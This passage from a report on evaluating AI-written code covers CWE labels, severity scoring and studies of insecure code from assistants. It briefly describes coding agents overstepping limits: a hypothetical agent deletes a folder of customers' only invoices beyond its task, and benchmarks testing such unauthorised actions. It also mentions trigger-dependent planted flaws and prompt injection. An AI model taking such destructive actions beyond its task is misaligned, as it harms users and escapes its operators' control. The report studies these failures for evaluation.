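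Prompt details that are relevant to the task can affect how secure the code is. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) compared requests at four levels of quality and found that all ten models produced more vulnerable code as the requests got worse. An evaluator testing for a hidden disposition therefore has to keep the two prompts equally clear, or the vaguer one may look like a trigger.

A paired test can show that a model writes worse code for some people, which is worth knowing whatever the cause, but even a solid difference wouldn't show that anyone intended it. Investigators would need evidence about the training to establish that. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained its model to write insecure code, and suggests that political training may have taught the model to associate certain names with bad behaviour in general.

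### Flawless code and an empty folder

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair the unsafe `download` function and check that it works. The agent writes the safe version. Then, to get a clean start for its tests, it deletes everything in `/srv/app/files`, including the only copies of some customers' invoices. Every grader described so far would correctly pass the code, because the code itself is fine.

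An evaluator who wants to catch this has to inspect the machine as well. In *RedCode*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) did so for 25 risky scenarios. Twelve came from earlier work on agent safety, such as deleting important files, and 13 came from the Python examples in CWE. They wrote 30 test programs for each scenario, then translated them into Bash, a language for system commands, and into plain English, for 4,050 test cases in all. After each run in an isolated container, a script checked what had happened, for example whether `/etc/passwd` was still there when the task was to delete it.

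Guo and colleagues tested agents built on 19 language models. The agents were more likely to refuse dangerous operations on the operating system than code with a technical flaw, and they refused less often when the request was in plain English. The models are now old, but repeating the test on newer ones still wouldn't show whether an agent would perform a harmful operation unasked, because the user in the test asks for it outright.

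Evaluations from 2026 have moved towards harmless requests. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent takes unauthorised actions on tasks it could finish without them. The paper treats this as a problem of authorisation, not ability, since an agent can complete the task and still do damage. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) uses vague but innocent requests, such as "prepare the directory for a clean run", which an unsafe agent might interpret too broadly.

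These tests must check that the agent did the work as well as that it caused no damage, because an agent that does nothing would pass a check for damage alone. Each task in *V³AST-Bench* (2026) therefore specifies a forbidden effect and, separately, how to check that the work is done. A harmless version of the task shows whether the agent can do the work at all. *Overeager Coding Agents* points out that the tester also has to log every route by which the agent could do harm, because unrecorded actions can't be counted against the agent.

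No CWE label for the finished code fits any of this, but one could fit the agent. If its makers let it delete files without asking, the agent is itself a product with a weakness, perhaps the missing authorization discussed earlier. Labeling that weakness is useful to the makers, but it doesn't measure how often the model would try to delete something.

### Safe here, dangerous there

The unsafe `download` function is harmless in a private script but a vulnerability on a public website. CWE-22 is a correct label in both settings, so the evaluator has to say which one the score assumes. Guo and colleagues had the same problem when they turned CWE's Python examples into tests. Many of the examples were too abstract to cause harm when run until the team added specific inputs and context.

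Business rules are harder, since there may be no visible mistake:

```python
def total(price, vouchers):
    for voucher in vouchers:
        price -= voucher.amount
    return max(price, 0)
```

This function is correct if the shop lets customers combine vouchers, but if the shop allows only one per order, customers can use it to get goods for free. Only the owner knows which rule applies. CWE does have entries for some broken rules. For example, CWE-837 covers actions that a user should be able to perform only once, so it fits well if the owner's rule is that each voucher works once and the function accepts the same one twice.

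As with missing authorization, the grader needs the owner's rule first, so the gap here isn't really in the catalogue. How much harm the flaw would cause also depends on the setting, which is a matter for severity scores.

### Extend CWE or classify behaviour separately?

MITRE has already extended CWE towards AI. According to Cisco, its AI working group takes public suggestions, decides which are in scope and develops those into entries. In April 2026 MITRE added a view that collects common AI-related weaknesses, and CWE 5.0 lets entries refer to stages in developing an AI system.

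Inventive HQ's *CWE-1446* lists four weaknesses in the grouping for flaws specific to AI. One is CWE-1427, prompt injection, in which a product builds its prompts so badly that the model confuses a user's text with the developer's instructions. Another is CWE-1426, which CIRCL's *CWE-1426* defines as using generative AI in a product without properly checking the output against the product's security, content or privacy policy.

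Both entries describe products that contain a model. Mattermost, a workplace chat program, got the CWE-1426 label because it didn't restrict which domains its AI plugin could contact, so an attacker could extract data. But if a company has a model write `download` and then publishes the function, neither label applies, because the finished website contains no AI. In version 4.17 of the catalogue, MITRE also discouraged people from using CWE-1426 for real vulnerabilities.

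The case for extending CWE is mostly practical, since analysers, vulnerability records and security teams already use its numbers. An entry for installing a package without verifying its name would suit the catalogue well, because people make this mistake too and it has an obvious remedy. But covering everything a model might do would make CWE less useful. MITRE keeps weaknesses separate from attacks, which is a large part of why one label works for thousands of products.

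Other researchers have written their own categories. *SABER* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, sorts harm into eight categories, including data destruction, damage to files and unauthorized access. *V³AST-Bench* uses a different set, and *Refusing the Impossible* has a separate taxonomy for hallucinations in code. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) draws its nine risk categories for coding agents from several standards, including CWE, OWASP and MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' techniques.

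These schemes don't match. If an agent wipes a folder that holds a database, *SABER* has separate categories for lost data and destructive file operations, while *V³AST-Bench* has a single category for destructive operations. CWE was meant to end this kind of confusion over names for software flaws, and the classification of agent behaviour is now roughly where the classification of software weaknesses was before 2006.

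| Danger | Does a CWE label fit? | What a new CWE entry could add | What a classification of behaviour could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented packages | Loosely | A name for installing unverified packages | Whether the model or the user supplied the name |
| Planted flaws | It describes the flaw but not the intent | Very little | Whether the rate changes with a trigger |
| Agent actions | Not for the code, sometimes for the agent | Weaknesses in the agent's permissions | What the agent deleted, exposed or changed |
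| Context | Yes, once somebody states the setting or rule | Better examples | Very little |

A separate classification works better for agent actions and for flaws that depend on a trigger. The two approaches provide different information about invented packages, so an evaluator could reasonably want both. Neither helps much with context, which requires a written statement of who will use the code and what they are allowed to do.

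It therefore seems best to use CWE labels only for the code and to record everything else alongside them. For each sample, an evaluator could list the CWE labels, any packages that didn't exist when the model named them, any actions outside the task, and the setting that the grader assumed. If the prompt also had an altered version, the record should link the two. The record for the agent that repaired `download` and emptied the folder would have no CWE labels, but it would list deleting the invoices as an action outside the task.

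## How should findings be weighted by severity?

Most evaluations of AI-written code count all insecure samples equally. *Poster* (2026), for example, tests eight models and has reviewers mark each program 0 if it is vulnerable and 1 if it is secure. A program that lets anyone on the internet run commands on a server then counts the same as one that puts too much detail in an error message. Weighting by severity would fix this, but severity depends heavily on where the code runs, which benchmarks often don't specify. The available weights are therefore rough, and the choice between them can change which model looks safer.

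Counting all findings equally is especially misleading when minor flaws are easier to confirm than serious ones. Pourleyli and colleagues warn of this problem in their own results, which came from agents attacking code that two analysers had passed. Resource exhaustion (CWE-400) and two weaknesses in randomness (CWE-338 and CWE-330) made up 56 of their 120 confirmed flaws. All three are easy to demonstrate and often do little direct damage. In many files, the agents also identified possible code injection (CWE-94), which is usually far more serious, but they never confirmed it. Pourleyli and colleagues recommend weighting confirmed flaws by severity in future. Even then, the CWE label is only a rough guide to severity, since a predictable random number is harmless in a dice game but very serious in a password-reset link.

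### What CVSS measures

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the obvious source of weights. It rates the severity of a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Scores below 4.0 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or above critical. FIRST, an international forum of incident response teams, owns CVSS and released version 4.0 in November 2023, but version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025, according to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025).

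Up to three groups of metrics determine a score. Base metrics, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), describe qualities of the vulnerability that stay the same over time and for every user. They include how an attacker reaches the flaw, what privileges the attacker needs, and how much harm an attack does. Threat metrics cover things that change, such as whether attackers have a working exploit. Environmental metrics adjust the score to one organisation's systems. (Version 4.0 also has supplemental metrics, which add information without changing the score.)

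CVSS 4.0 has a separate name for each combination of metrics: CVSS-B for base metrics alone, CVSS-BT with threat metrics, CVSS-BE with environmental metrics and CVSS-BTE with both. According to The Hacker News' *CVSS 4.0 Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), FIRST wanted to stress that CVSS is more than the base score. But the NVD, the US vulnerability database, assesses only the base metrics. According to FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), a score without the other two groups uses worst-case values for them.

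Even a base score requires facts about a product. The table below applies the version 3.1 formula to the unsafe `download` function, assuming an attacker can read any file but change nothing.

| Who can send a file name | Base score | Band |
|---|---:|---|
| Anyone on the internet | 7.5 | High |
| Any customer who has logged in | 6.5 | Medium |
| Administrators only | 4.9 | Medium |
| Only the owner, in a private script | None | Not a vulnerability |

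In *From Model to Breach*, Vallez, Sternfeld and colleagues (2025) could not score the severity of generated snippets directly because they did not know how the code would be deployed, and so did not know the attack route or the required privileges. They used a typical score for each CWE instead.

### A scoring system for weaknesses

MITRE's *Common Weakness Scoring System (CWSS)* (2014) is a separate system designed for flaws that nobody has yet shown to be exploitable, such as the thousands of warnings a code scanner can produce. It multiplies three subscores. The first, from 0 to 100, covers the possible damage, any protection within the software, and the scorer's confidence that the finding is real. The second, from 0 to 1, covers the barriers an attacker must overcome. The third, also from 0 to 1, covers the setting, including the impact on the business and the chance that somebody discovers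 the flaw. A path traversal finding with subscores of 80, 0.9 and 0.5 would get 36 out of 100.

CWSS suits generated code better than CVSS in two ways. Evaluators can give doubtful findings less weight, which would help with graders that raise many false alarms. They can also enter "unknown" for a missing fact, which gives that factor a weight of 0.5. CVSS had no such option, and MITRE reports that the NVD and others filled gaps with whatever values produced the highest score.

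However, "Unknown" usually lowers a CWSS score, and MITRE listed this bias towards low scores as something it might fix later. For a standalone function, most facts about the setting would be unknown, so the score would largely reflect missing information.

CWSS doesn't seem to be widely used. In 2014 its main users were security consultants and companies that sell code analysers, and MITRE said the schedule for developing it further was uncertain. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, published it as a recommendation in 2015. None of the severity-weighted evaluations described below uses it.

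### The formula behind the Top 25

The Top 25 offers another possible set of weights, because MITRE calculates a score for each weakness:

score = frequency × severity × 100

frequency = (records for this weakness − fewest for any weakness) / (most for any weakness − fewest)

severity = (mean CVSS for this weakness − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

The CVSS figures are base scores from version 3.0 or 3.1. MITRE leaves out records scored only under other versions, because the versions calculate scores differently.

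Suppose the rarest weakness in the data has one record, the most common has 5,001, and CVSS scores range from 2 to 10. Weakness X has 2,501 records with a mean score of 6.0, and weakness Y has 501 records with a mean score of 9.6.

| | Records | Mean CVSS | Frequency | Severity | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| X | 2,501 | 6.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 25.0 |
| Y | 501 | 9.6 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 9.5 |

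X ranks far above Y. Even if every vulnerability from Y had a severity score of 10, Y would need 1,251 records to match X. The rarest weakness scores zero, no matter how severe it is.

That is reasonable for a list meant to show the software industry where to direct its effort. MITRE believes the list shouldn't highlight mistakes that developers aren't making. But the score is a poor weight for a benchmark, which already measures how often the model writes each flaw. If a model writes ten programs with X and ten with Y, these weights treat the X flaws as 2.6 times as serious, although Y flaws are much worse on average. The extra weight comes from how often people have reported X in existing products.

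The number of records also depends on how broad a category is. *A Suite of Metrics for Calculating the Most Significant Security Relevant Software Flaw Types* (Mell and Gueye, 2020) recalculated the 2019 list, also counting each record under the parents of its label. The average number of records per weakness rose from 88 to 295, and the number of classes in the top 25 rose from 8 to 16. MITRE has since changed how it handles labels, but it still ranks broad and narrow entries together. An evaluator who labelled the flaw in `download` CWE-23 instead of CWE-22 would probably give it a far smaller weight, because few records use CWE-23.

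Mell and Gueye also ranked weaknesses separately by frequency, ease of exploitation and impact. For classes, the rankings by frequency and ease of exploitation differed more than two random rankings typically would. A single combined score hides this difference, and they note that there is no known correct answer to guide how to combine the measures.

### What an average hides

Using only a typical CVSS score for each CWE, without frequency, avoids some of these problems, but vulnerabilities with the same CWE can have very different scores. For example, if all the vulnerabilities from one weakness score 7, while half of those from another score 4 and half score 10, both weaknesses have a mean score of 7.

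Other ways of combining the scores give the two weaknesses different results. *Security of LLM-generated Code* follows GitHub's method, which takes the 75th percentile, so the second weakness would get a 10. Vallez and colleagues raise two to the power of each score, average the results and take the base-2 logarithm. This gives severe vulnerabilities more influence, and the second weakness would get about 9.0. The first weakness gets 7 under all three methods.

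Any of these figures may be wrong for a particular generated program. Vallez and colleagues add that reported vulnerabilities tend to be the more severe ones, so typical scores probably overstate the harm from a flaw in generated code.

### Flaws that attackers exploit

An evaluator could instead weight flaws by whether attackers exploit them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency keeps a catalogue of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV), and MITRE gives the number of KEV entries beside each weakness in the 2025 Top 25. The two measures often disagree:

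| Rank in 2025 | Weakness | Known exploited vulnerabilities |
|---:|---|---:|
| 1 | Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 7 |
| 2 | SQL injection (CWE-89) | 4 |
| 3 | Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | 0 |
| 7 | Use after free (CWE-416) | 14 |
| 9 | OS command injection (CWE-78) | 20 |
| 15 | Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 11 |

Seven of the 25 weaknesses have no entry. In a December 2025 message to a CWE mailing list, Joe Jarzombek asked MITRE why those seven were on the list. They can be listed because the formula doesn't include exploitation. He was also unsure why cross-site request forgery had no entries. One plausible reason is that the attack needs a logged-in victim to open a hostile page, which makes it less useful for breaking into many systems at once.

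A count of zero known exploited vulnerabilities doesn't show that a weakness is harmless, because known exploitation is rare. MITRE's *CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Methodology* found 182 exploited vulnerabilities in that year's data, or about one in every 215 records. At that rate, a weakness with 200 records would have about one on average, so having none would mean little. The zero for cross-site request forgery is more informative, since a weakness ranked third must have many more than 200 records.

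KEV counts are too small to make good weights. MITRE ran the Top 25 formula on the 182 KEV records alone and stopped at ten weaknesses, because below that a single record could change the ranking. The weakness in 11th place had only four records. An evaluator who used these counts as weights would score a model's cross-site request forgery flaws at zero. Attackers also tend to choose products that many organisations use, unlike a function that a model wrote for one small company.

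### When the weights change the winner

Suppose Model A and Model B each write 100 programs. Model A's programs contain ten flaws rated 4.3, and Model B's contain five rated 9.8. A score of 4.3 is typical of cross-site request forgery that lets an attacker make a minor change, while 9.8 is typical of command injection that anyone on the internet can exploit.

| How the evaluator counts | Model A | Model B | Which looks safer? |
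|---|---:|---:|---|
| Number of flaws | 10 | 5 | B |
| Sum of CVSS scores | 43 | 49 | A |
| Sum, if only administrators can reach B's flaws | 43 | 36 | B |
| Sum, if each extra point doubles the harm | 197 | 4,457 | A |

Adding the scores narrowly reverses the ranking. If only administrators can reach the command injection, its score falls from 9.8 to 7.2 and B looks safer again, although neither model's code has changed. The last row raises two to the power of each score, as Vallez and colleagues do, which makes B look about 23 times worse than A. Using ten instead of two would make B look more than 150,000 times worse.

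Chance could also explain the small gap between 43 and 49. With five flaws in 100 independent programs, the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 11%, so B's total could be from about 16 to 111. A's could be from 21 to 76 by the same calculation. Weighting tends to increase this uncertainty because a few severe findings make up much of the total. It also magnifies grading errors, since one false alarm rated 9.8 adds more to the total than two real flaws rated 4.3.

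### Does it make sense to add CVSS scores?

Many critics would reject the sums in that table because they regard CVSS scores as ordinal, meaning that the scores rank vulnerabilities but don't measure the distances between them. A vulnerability rated 8 is worse than one rated 4, but not necessarily twice as bad. On that view, any other scale that kept the same order would be just as valid, so the ranking of A and B would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. If A's flaws each scored 5.0 and B's 9.9 on such a scale, the totals would be 50 and 49.5, and B would look safer.

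*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) cites criticism that the CVSS base formula is not "empirically or theoretically justified" and that companies wrongly use the base score as a measure of risk. *CVSS is the worst compression algorithm ever*, a post on a security mailing list, objects that CVSS reduces complex qualitative information to a number. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps organisations handle vulnerabilities, wants to avoid that step. Its *Representing Information* sets design goals for its own process that include qualitative inputs and outputs, with no unjustified shift to calculation in between.

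NIST compared the CVSS formula with the judgement of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average difference of 0.13 points and a maximum of 0.40. The formula therefore closely matches what those experts think. But adding the scores assumes that ten vulnerabilities rated 4.3 do as much harm as 4.4 vulnerabilities rated 9.8, and the comparison doesn't show that.

Vallez and colleagues avoid simple addition by treating CVSS as a logarithmic scale, on which each point multiplies the harm. They say this is a common assumption in insurance research on cyberattacks, where harm means money lost. But they acknowledge that security practitioners often criticise it for reading too much into a score meant to show how urgently to fix a problem. Evidence on actual losses could show which scale is more accurate, but a benchmark doesn't provide any.

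### Attempts to weight generated code

The simplest approach is to use the severity level that an analyser gives each warning. *Prompt Structure Redistributes, Not Reduces* (2026) does this with Bandit when comparing versions of a prompt. High-severity warnings generally concern patterns that security tools associate with greater risk, while low-severity ones often concern problems such as poor exception handling. This approach takes no extra work and at least separates the two. But analysers usually set one level per rule, so a warning gets the same level whether the code runs on a public website or a private laptop.

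*WildCode Revisited* (2025) converts severity levels into numerical weights, adds them up and normalises the total to get an average. The choice of divisor matters for scores like this. If Model A wrote another ten flaws rated 1.0, its average per flaw would fall from 4.3 to 2.65, making it look safer even though it had produced more flaws. Dividing the total by the number of programs avoids this problem.

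*Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) removes duplicate vulnerabilities, then adds up the CVSS 3.1 scores for each of three models. Nine of the 17 distinct vulnerabilities appeared in code from all three, so they presumably add the same amount to every total. Removing duplicates also seems to give a flaw the same weight whether a model writes it once or repeatedly. The paper's counts of low, medium, high and critical vulnerabilities for each model are more useful than the totals.

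*Security of LLM-generated Code* also sorts weaknesses into these four bands. Most of the weaknesses it studied were high or critical, so the bands did little to separate them. Other benchmarks with tasks drawn from the Top 25 may well have the same problem, because that list is based partly on severity.

The most developed proposal is by Vallez and colleagues. Their Prompt Exposure score combines the severity of a weakness with how often a model produces it and how natural the prompt is. They reword each prompt ten times, because a small change can matter a great deal. For one web page, CodeLlama 34B wrote vulnerable code all 25 times with one wording and never with another that meant the same. If the severity is the same for every wording, then

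Prompt Exposure = severity + log₂(average of *P* × *R*),

with a minimum of zero. *P* is the share of valid answers that are vulnerable, and *R*, from 0 to 1, estimates how likely somebody is to use that wording.

Path traversal has a severity of 7.7 in this scheme. Suppose a model writes 40% of its `download` functions insecurely (*P* = 0.4) when the prompt has a natural wording (*R* = 0.8), and 10% (*P* = 0.1) when the wording is odd (*R* = 0.2). The average of *P* × *R* is (0.32 + 0.02) / 2, or 0.17, and the Prompt Exposure score is about 5.1. Halving both rates of insecure code would lower the score by exactly one point. A model's overall score, Model Exposure, is calculated by raising two to the power of each Prompt Exposure score, averaging the results, and taking the base-2 logarithm of that average.

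They tested seven models, none of them current, on 17 Python prompts adapted from Pearce and colleagues. Four of the results show how much the ranking can change:

| Model | Vulnerable code | Model Exposure (lower is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| CodeLlama 70B | 32% | 3.9 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 27% | 4.7 |
| CodeLlama 34B | 24% | 4.9 |
| StarCoder2 | 14% | 4.0 |

CodeLlama 70B had the highest rate of vulnerable code of the seven models but the best Model Exposure score. Vallez and colleagues explain that many of its flaws were cross-site scripting, which had the lowest severity in the study at 6.4.

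Severity seems to explain only part of CodeLlama 70B's rise from last place to first. Without the severity ratings, the published scores would still move it from last to about fourth, and that improvement must come from how the score weights wordings and averages over prompts. Restoring the ratings moves it to first, but it leads the next two models by only 0.1. About half of its total, before the final conversion, comes from a single path traversal prompt that all seven models handled badly.

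*R* is also a questionable measure of how people use coding assistants. It depends on how predictable the wording is to a language model, and a predictable sentence isn't necessarily a common request. Records of real requests would be better evidence. Still, Vallez and colleagues publish a score for every prompt, so readers can see where a model's total comes from.

### Results that readers can weight themselves

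Since no set of weights suits every reader, an evaluator should publish the number of flaws for each CWE, a severity band and the setting that the band assumes. For the two invented models, the report could look like this:

| Weakness | Assumed setting | Band | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-site request forgery (CWE-352) | Public website, victim logged in, minor change | Medium | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
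| OS command injection (CWE-78) | Public website, no login | Critical | 0 of 100 | 5 of 100 |

The command injection's severity band would be high instead of critical if only administrators could reach it. A company building an internal tool could lower the band without grading the code again.

The evaluator should choose the setting when writing the task, because severity depends partly on details such as who supplies the file name. If the task leaves the setting open, the evaluator should give a range of severity bands rather than pick the worst. Bands are crude, since scores of 6.9 and 7.0 fall in different bands, but people can assign them by judgement without claiming to know severity to a tenth of a point.

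For readers who want to know which model is safer overall, the evaluator can state how much worse one kind of flaw would have to be than another for the ranking to change. In this example, Model B is safer unless one command injection is worse than two cases of cross-site request forgery. For a public website it almost certainly is, so Model A would be the better choice there if the difference between the models isn't due to chance.

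## How much insecure code have studies of AI assistants found?

Published rates of insecure AI-written code range from about 11% to more than 60%. Much of this range comes from how researchers choose and grade the tasks, since the same model can pass two thirds of one test and barely a third of another. Newer models write working, secure code more often than older ones, but in the largest recent study, 13% to 28% of single attempts by the newest flagship models produced code that worked but was insecure.

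### GitHub Copilot in 2021

The best-known figure, about 40% insecure, comes from Pearce and colleagues, who tested GitHub Copilot in August 2021, two months after its release. Copilot wrote 1,689 programs for 89 scenarios. The main set had 54 scenarios in C and Python, three for each of 18 weaknesses in the 2021 CWE Top 25. The researchers left out the other seven weaknesses because their set-up couldn't test them. A smaller set varied the prompt for a single SQL injection task, and another covered hardware designs in Verilog.

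In the main set, 477 of 1,084 programs (44%) had the target weakness, so the rate in the two smaller sets must have been about a third. C programs were worse than Python programs, at 50% against 38%. Adding up the results for each weakness shows how much they varied:

| Weakness | Insecure programs | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Use of a null pointer (CWE-476) | 58 of 66 | 88% |
| OS command injection (CWE-78) | 55 of 66 | 83% |
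| Path traversal (CWE-22) | 29 of 48 | 60% |
| SQL injection (CWE-89) | 33 of 57 | 58% |
| Cross-site scripting (CWE-79) | 12 of 63 | 19% |

Without the first two weaknesses, the rate for the main set would have been 38%.

Pearce and colleagues used CodeQL to grade 40 of the 54 scenarios and graded the other 14 by reading the code. The rates of insecure code were similar, at 43% and 48%, but the two groups covered different weaknesses, so comparing them doesn't test CodeQL's accuracy. The researchers also graded leniently. They counted a program as secure if Copilot built a dangerous database query but stopped before using it, and they assumed that any undefined function the program called was safe.

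"Asleep at the Keyboard?" counted each distinct program once, however many times Copilot suggested it. A programmer in a hurry would probably take the first suggestion, which was insecure in 24 of the 54 scenarios (44%).

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot Generated Code* repeated part of the experiment in 2023. According to *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), Copilot's share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%. The starting figure is below 44% presumably because the replication used only some of the original scenarios, so the 27.25% is not comparable with the original 40%.

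### Do people write less secure code with an assistant?

Benchmarks grade a model's unedited output, but programmers can reject or fix its suggestions. User studies measure the finished code, and most include a group that works without AI.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave participants five security-related tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Those with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. This overconfidence is itself a problem, because people who trust their code have little reason to check it.

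Sandoval and colleagues found a milder result when they had people write C code. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that participants with AI suggestions produced only 10% more security bugs than the control group.

Both experiments found less secure code with an assistant, so their results differ mainly in the size of the effect. The tasks probably explain part of the difference. Perry and colleagues chose problems that required security knowledge, where a bad suggestion can determine whether the answer is secure. C programmers make many memory errors on their own, which leaves less room for an assistant to make things worse. Counting bugs also differs from judging whether an answer is secure, because a program with one serious bug and a program with six would both be judged insecure.

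*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) tested 44 professional developers, each working both with and without Copilot. The tasks required security APIs, which are ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption. Copilot helped the developers write working code, especially on the harder tasks. But nobody produced a fully secure solution, with or without Copilot, even though the researchers had told them that security would count.

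Since everyone failed in both conditions, that measure can't show whether Copilot made the code more or less secure. It does show that matching unaided professionals is not a high standard on tasks like these. Few participants explicitly considered security when they used Copilot, and many didn't realise that their final code was insecure. Copilot sometimes produced better revisions when given security-focused prompts, but it did not reliably spot every kind of mistake.

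### Code that ended up in real projects

In *Security Weaknesses of Copilot-Generated Code in GitHub Projects* (2023), Fu and colleagues collected Copilot-generated snippets from GitHub projects and checked them for every CWE they could, rather than for one target weakness. They also asked Copilot Chat to repair the snippets, and it fixed some of the problems.

Copilot code from public repositories is closer to ordinary use than a benchmark, because programmers chose the tasks and kept the results. However, researchers can collect only code they can identify as Copilot's, usually because someone labeled it. Programmers who credit Copilot in public may differ from those who don't, and code in a public repository may be a class exercise that is never run.

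Programmers' own impressions are weaker evidence. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* reports that 56.4% of software professionals in a survey by Snyk, which sells a code scanner, said insecure suggestions were common. The figure doesn't show how many of those suggestions programmers accepted.

### 32 models and 380,800 programs

*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, an October 2026 study from Ruhr University Bochum, is the most detailed study of recent models. It covers three successive releases from each of seven model families. Google's and OpenAI's models are proprietary, while Qwen, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax publish their weights, so anyone can download and run their models. Where a company offered both a flagship and a smaller, cheaper "compact" model, the researchers usually tested both.

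Each of the 32 models wrote 100 programs for each of the 119 tasks in CWEval, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues that runs both functional tests and attacks. The prompts did not mention security.

The study uses two measures that Cannavale and colleagues introduced earlier in 2026. The functionality-security gap is

gap = func@k − func-sec@k.

With one attempt per task (k = 1), the gap is simply the share of programs that work but are insecure. The conditional vulnerability rate leaves out broken programs:

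conditional vulnerability rate = (*p* − *b*) / *p*,

where *p* is the number of programs that pass the functional tests and *b* is the number that pass the security test as well.

The results for Google's flagship models show why both measures are useful. The study reports how often the models' code worked, the gap for the newest model, and how much the gap changed. The other figures below follow from these three.

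| Single attempts | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|
| Works | 69% | 94% |
| Works and is secure | 38% | 66% |
| Works but is insecure (the gap) | 31% | 28% |
| Insecure share of working code | 44% | 30% |

The gap hardly changed, and the change was not statistically significant. But the share of working programs that were insecure fell from 44% with the old model to 30% with the new one. The gap stayed wide because the new model also solves many tasks that the old one couldn't, and some of those additional working programs are insecure.

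In every family, the newest flagship wrote more code that was both working and secure than the first one did. The newest flagships' gaps ranged from 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. With 50 attempts per task, every family's gap was smaller, because a model is more likely to write at least one secure program in 50 tries.

Newer models were not always more secure, though. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse than its predecessor, GPT-5, which had a gap of about 10%. Qwen's middle release, a model specialised for code, was clearly the least secure Qwen flagship on six of the 16 weaknesses that models handled worst.

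Cheaper models were not always less secure. In 13 of 22 comparisons between a compact model and its flagship, the gaps did not differ significantly. The compact model had the wider gap in eight of the other nine. In the ninth, Gemini 3.7 Flash had a narrower gap than Gemini 3.1 Pro when each had a single attempt.

### Flaws that nearly every model writes

Two weaknesses stayed near the maximum in almost every model: log injection (CWE-117) and HTTP response splitting (CWE-113). In both, the program forgets to remove line breaks from outside input. The typical insecure Python program for log injection builds a log entry like this:

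```python
entry = f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"
```

If a visitor sends a message containing a line break followed by `[09:14] Received: payment confirmed`, the log shows two entries, and the second is a forgery. HTTP response splitting is the same mistake in a web server's response headers, where a line break lets an attacker add headers or change the page.

The fix takes only one step, so models probably don't fail for lack of coding ability. GPT-5 made this fix in more than half of its working programs for CWE-113, although GPT-5.6 Sol lost part of that gain. Programmers often rely on the logging system to handle line breaks, and models may have learned the same habit. Forged log entries are also usually less harmful than flaws such as command injection, so a failure rate near 100% is less serious than it sounds.

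Some newer models also brought back flaws that older ones had avoided. The newest flagships from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek did worse on resource exhaustion (CWE-400), and the researchers found one shared cause. The earlier models wrote text searches that compared plain strings, while the newest ones wrote searches that treated the user's search term as a regular expression, which describes a pattern of text to match. A carefully chosen pattern can keep the program busy for a very long time. The new version is more flexible, but it gives an attacker control over both the pattern and the text.

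OpenAI's newest models were also worse than its first ones at avoiding reads outside a buffer (CWE-125). Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of integer overflow (CWE-190) among the newest models, although Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost never made that mistake. A company that upgrades because the average has improved could therefore get more of the flaw it cares about.

### The same weakness in another language

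C had the highest rate of insecure working code in 27 of the 32 models. This was not just because C programs have memory errors, since C also came first on the 15 weaknesses that CWEval tests in all five languages. For individual weaknesses, the differences between languages can be enormous:

| Weakness | Insecure share of working code |
|---|---|
| Improper check of a cryptographic signature (CWE-347) | 73% in Go, 71% in C, 4% in Python |
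| Deserialization of untrusted data (CWE-502) | 80% in Python, 0% in JavaScript |

Much of this is due to the libraries. In the signature task, a program has to verify a login token. Python's library requires the programmer to name the permitted algorithm before it will decode a token, so nearly every Python program names one. Programs in C, Go and JavaScript often verified the signature with the right key but accepted any algorithm from the HMAC family. That breaks the rule the task tests, but an attacker without the key normally still couldn't forge a token, so the 73% may overstate the practical danger.

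The 80% for Python is partly due to the benchmark's prompt, which imports an unsafe loader for YAML, a common data format. Most programs use that loader. About one in five call the safe function instead, and all the inspected programs that did so were secure. JavaScript's loader is safe by default. A team could take advantage of the model's tendency to use functions from its prompt by putting safe ones in the files it is given.

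These rates are less certain than the number of programs suggests, because several of the 31 weaknesses have only one or two tasks. CWEval is also older than most of the models, so some may have been trained on it. That could exaggerate the improvement over time, but it can't explain the regressions.

### Smarter but not safer?

In *Smarter, but Not Safer*, Cannavale and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same benchmark. They tested four versions each of GPT, Claude Sonnet and Llama, with ten samples per task. The gap narrowed significantly for GPT and Claude but not for Llama, the only one of the three families with downloadable weights.

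*Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* confirms much of the earlier study. In both, no model family closed the gap, log injection and response splitting remained almost universal, and the newest proprietary models got worse at avoiding out-of-bounds reads. The GPT results are also close, with the single-attempt gap falling from 36% to 14% in the earlier study and from 30% to 13% in the later one.

Their main factual disagreement is about models with downloadable weights. All five such families in the later study narrowed the gap significantly by their newest release, whether measured on one attempt or on 50. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a proprietary model, had a gap of 28%, nearly as wide as the 29.6% that Cannavale and colleagues found for Llama 4 Scout. Llama was evidently not representative of the other open models. In the later study, open and proprietary models differed on only one weakness, the signature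 check, where every proprietary family improved and no open family made a comparable gain.

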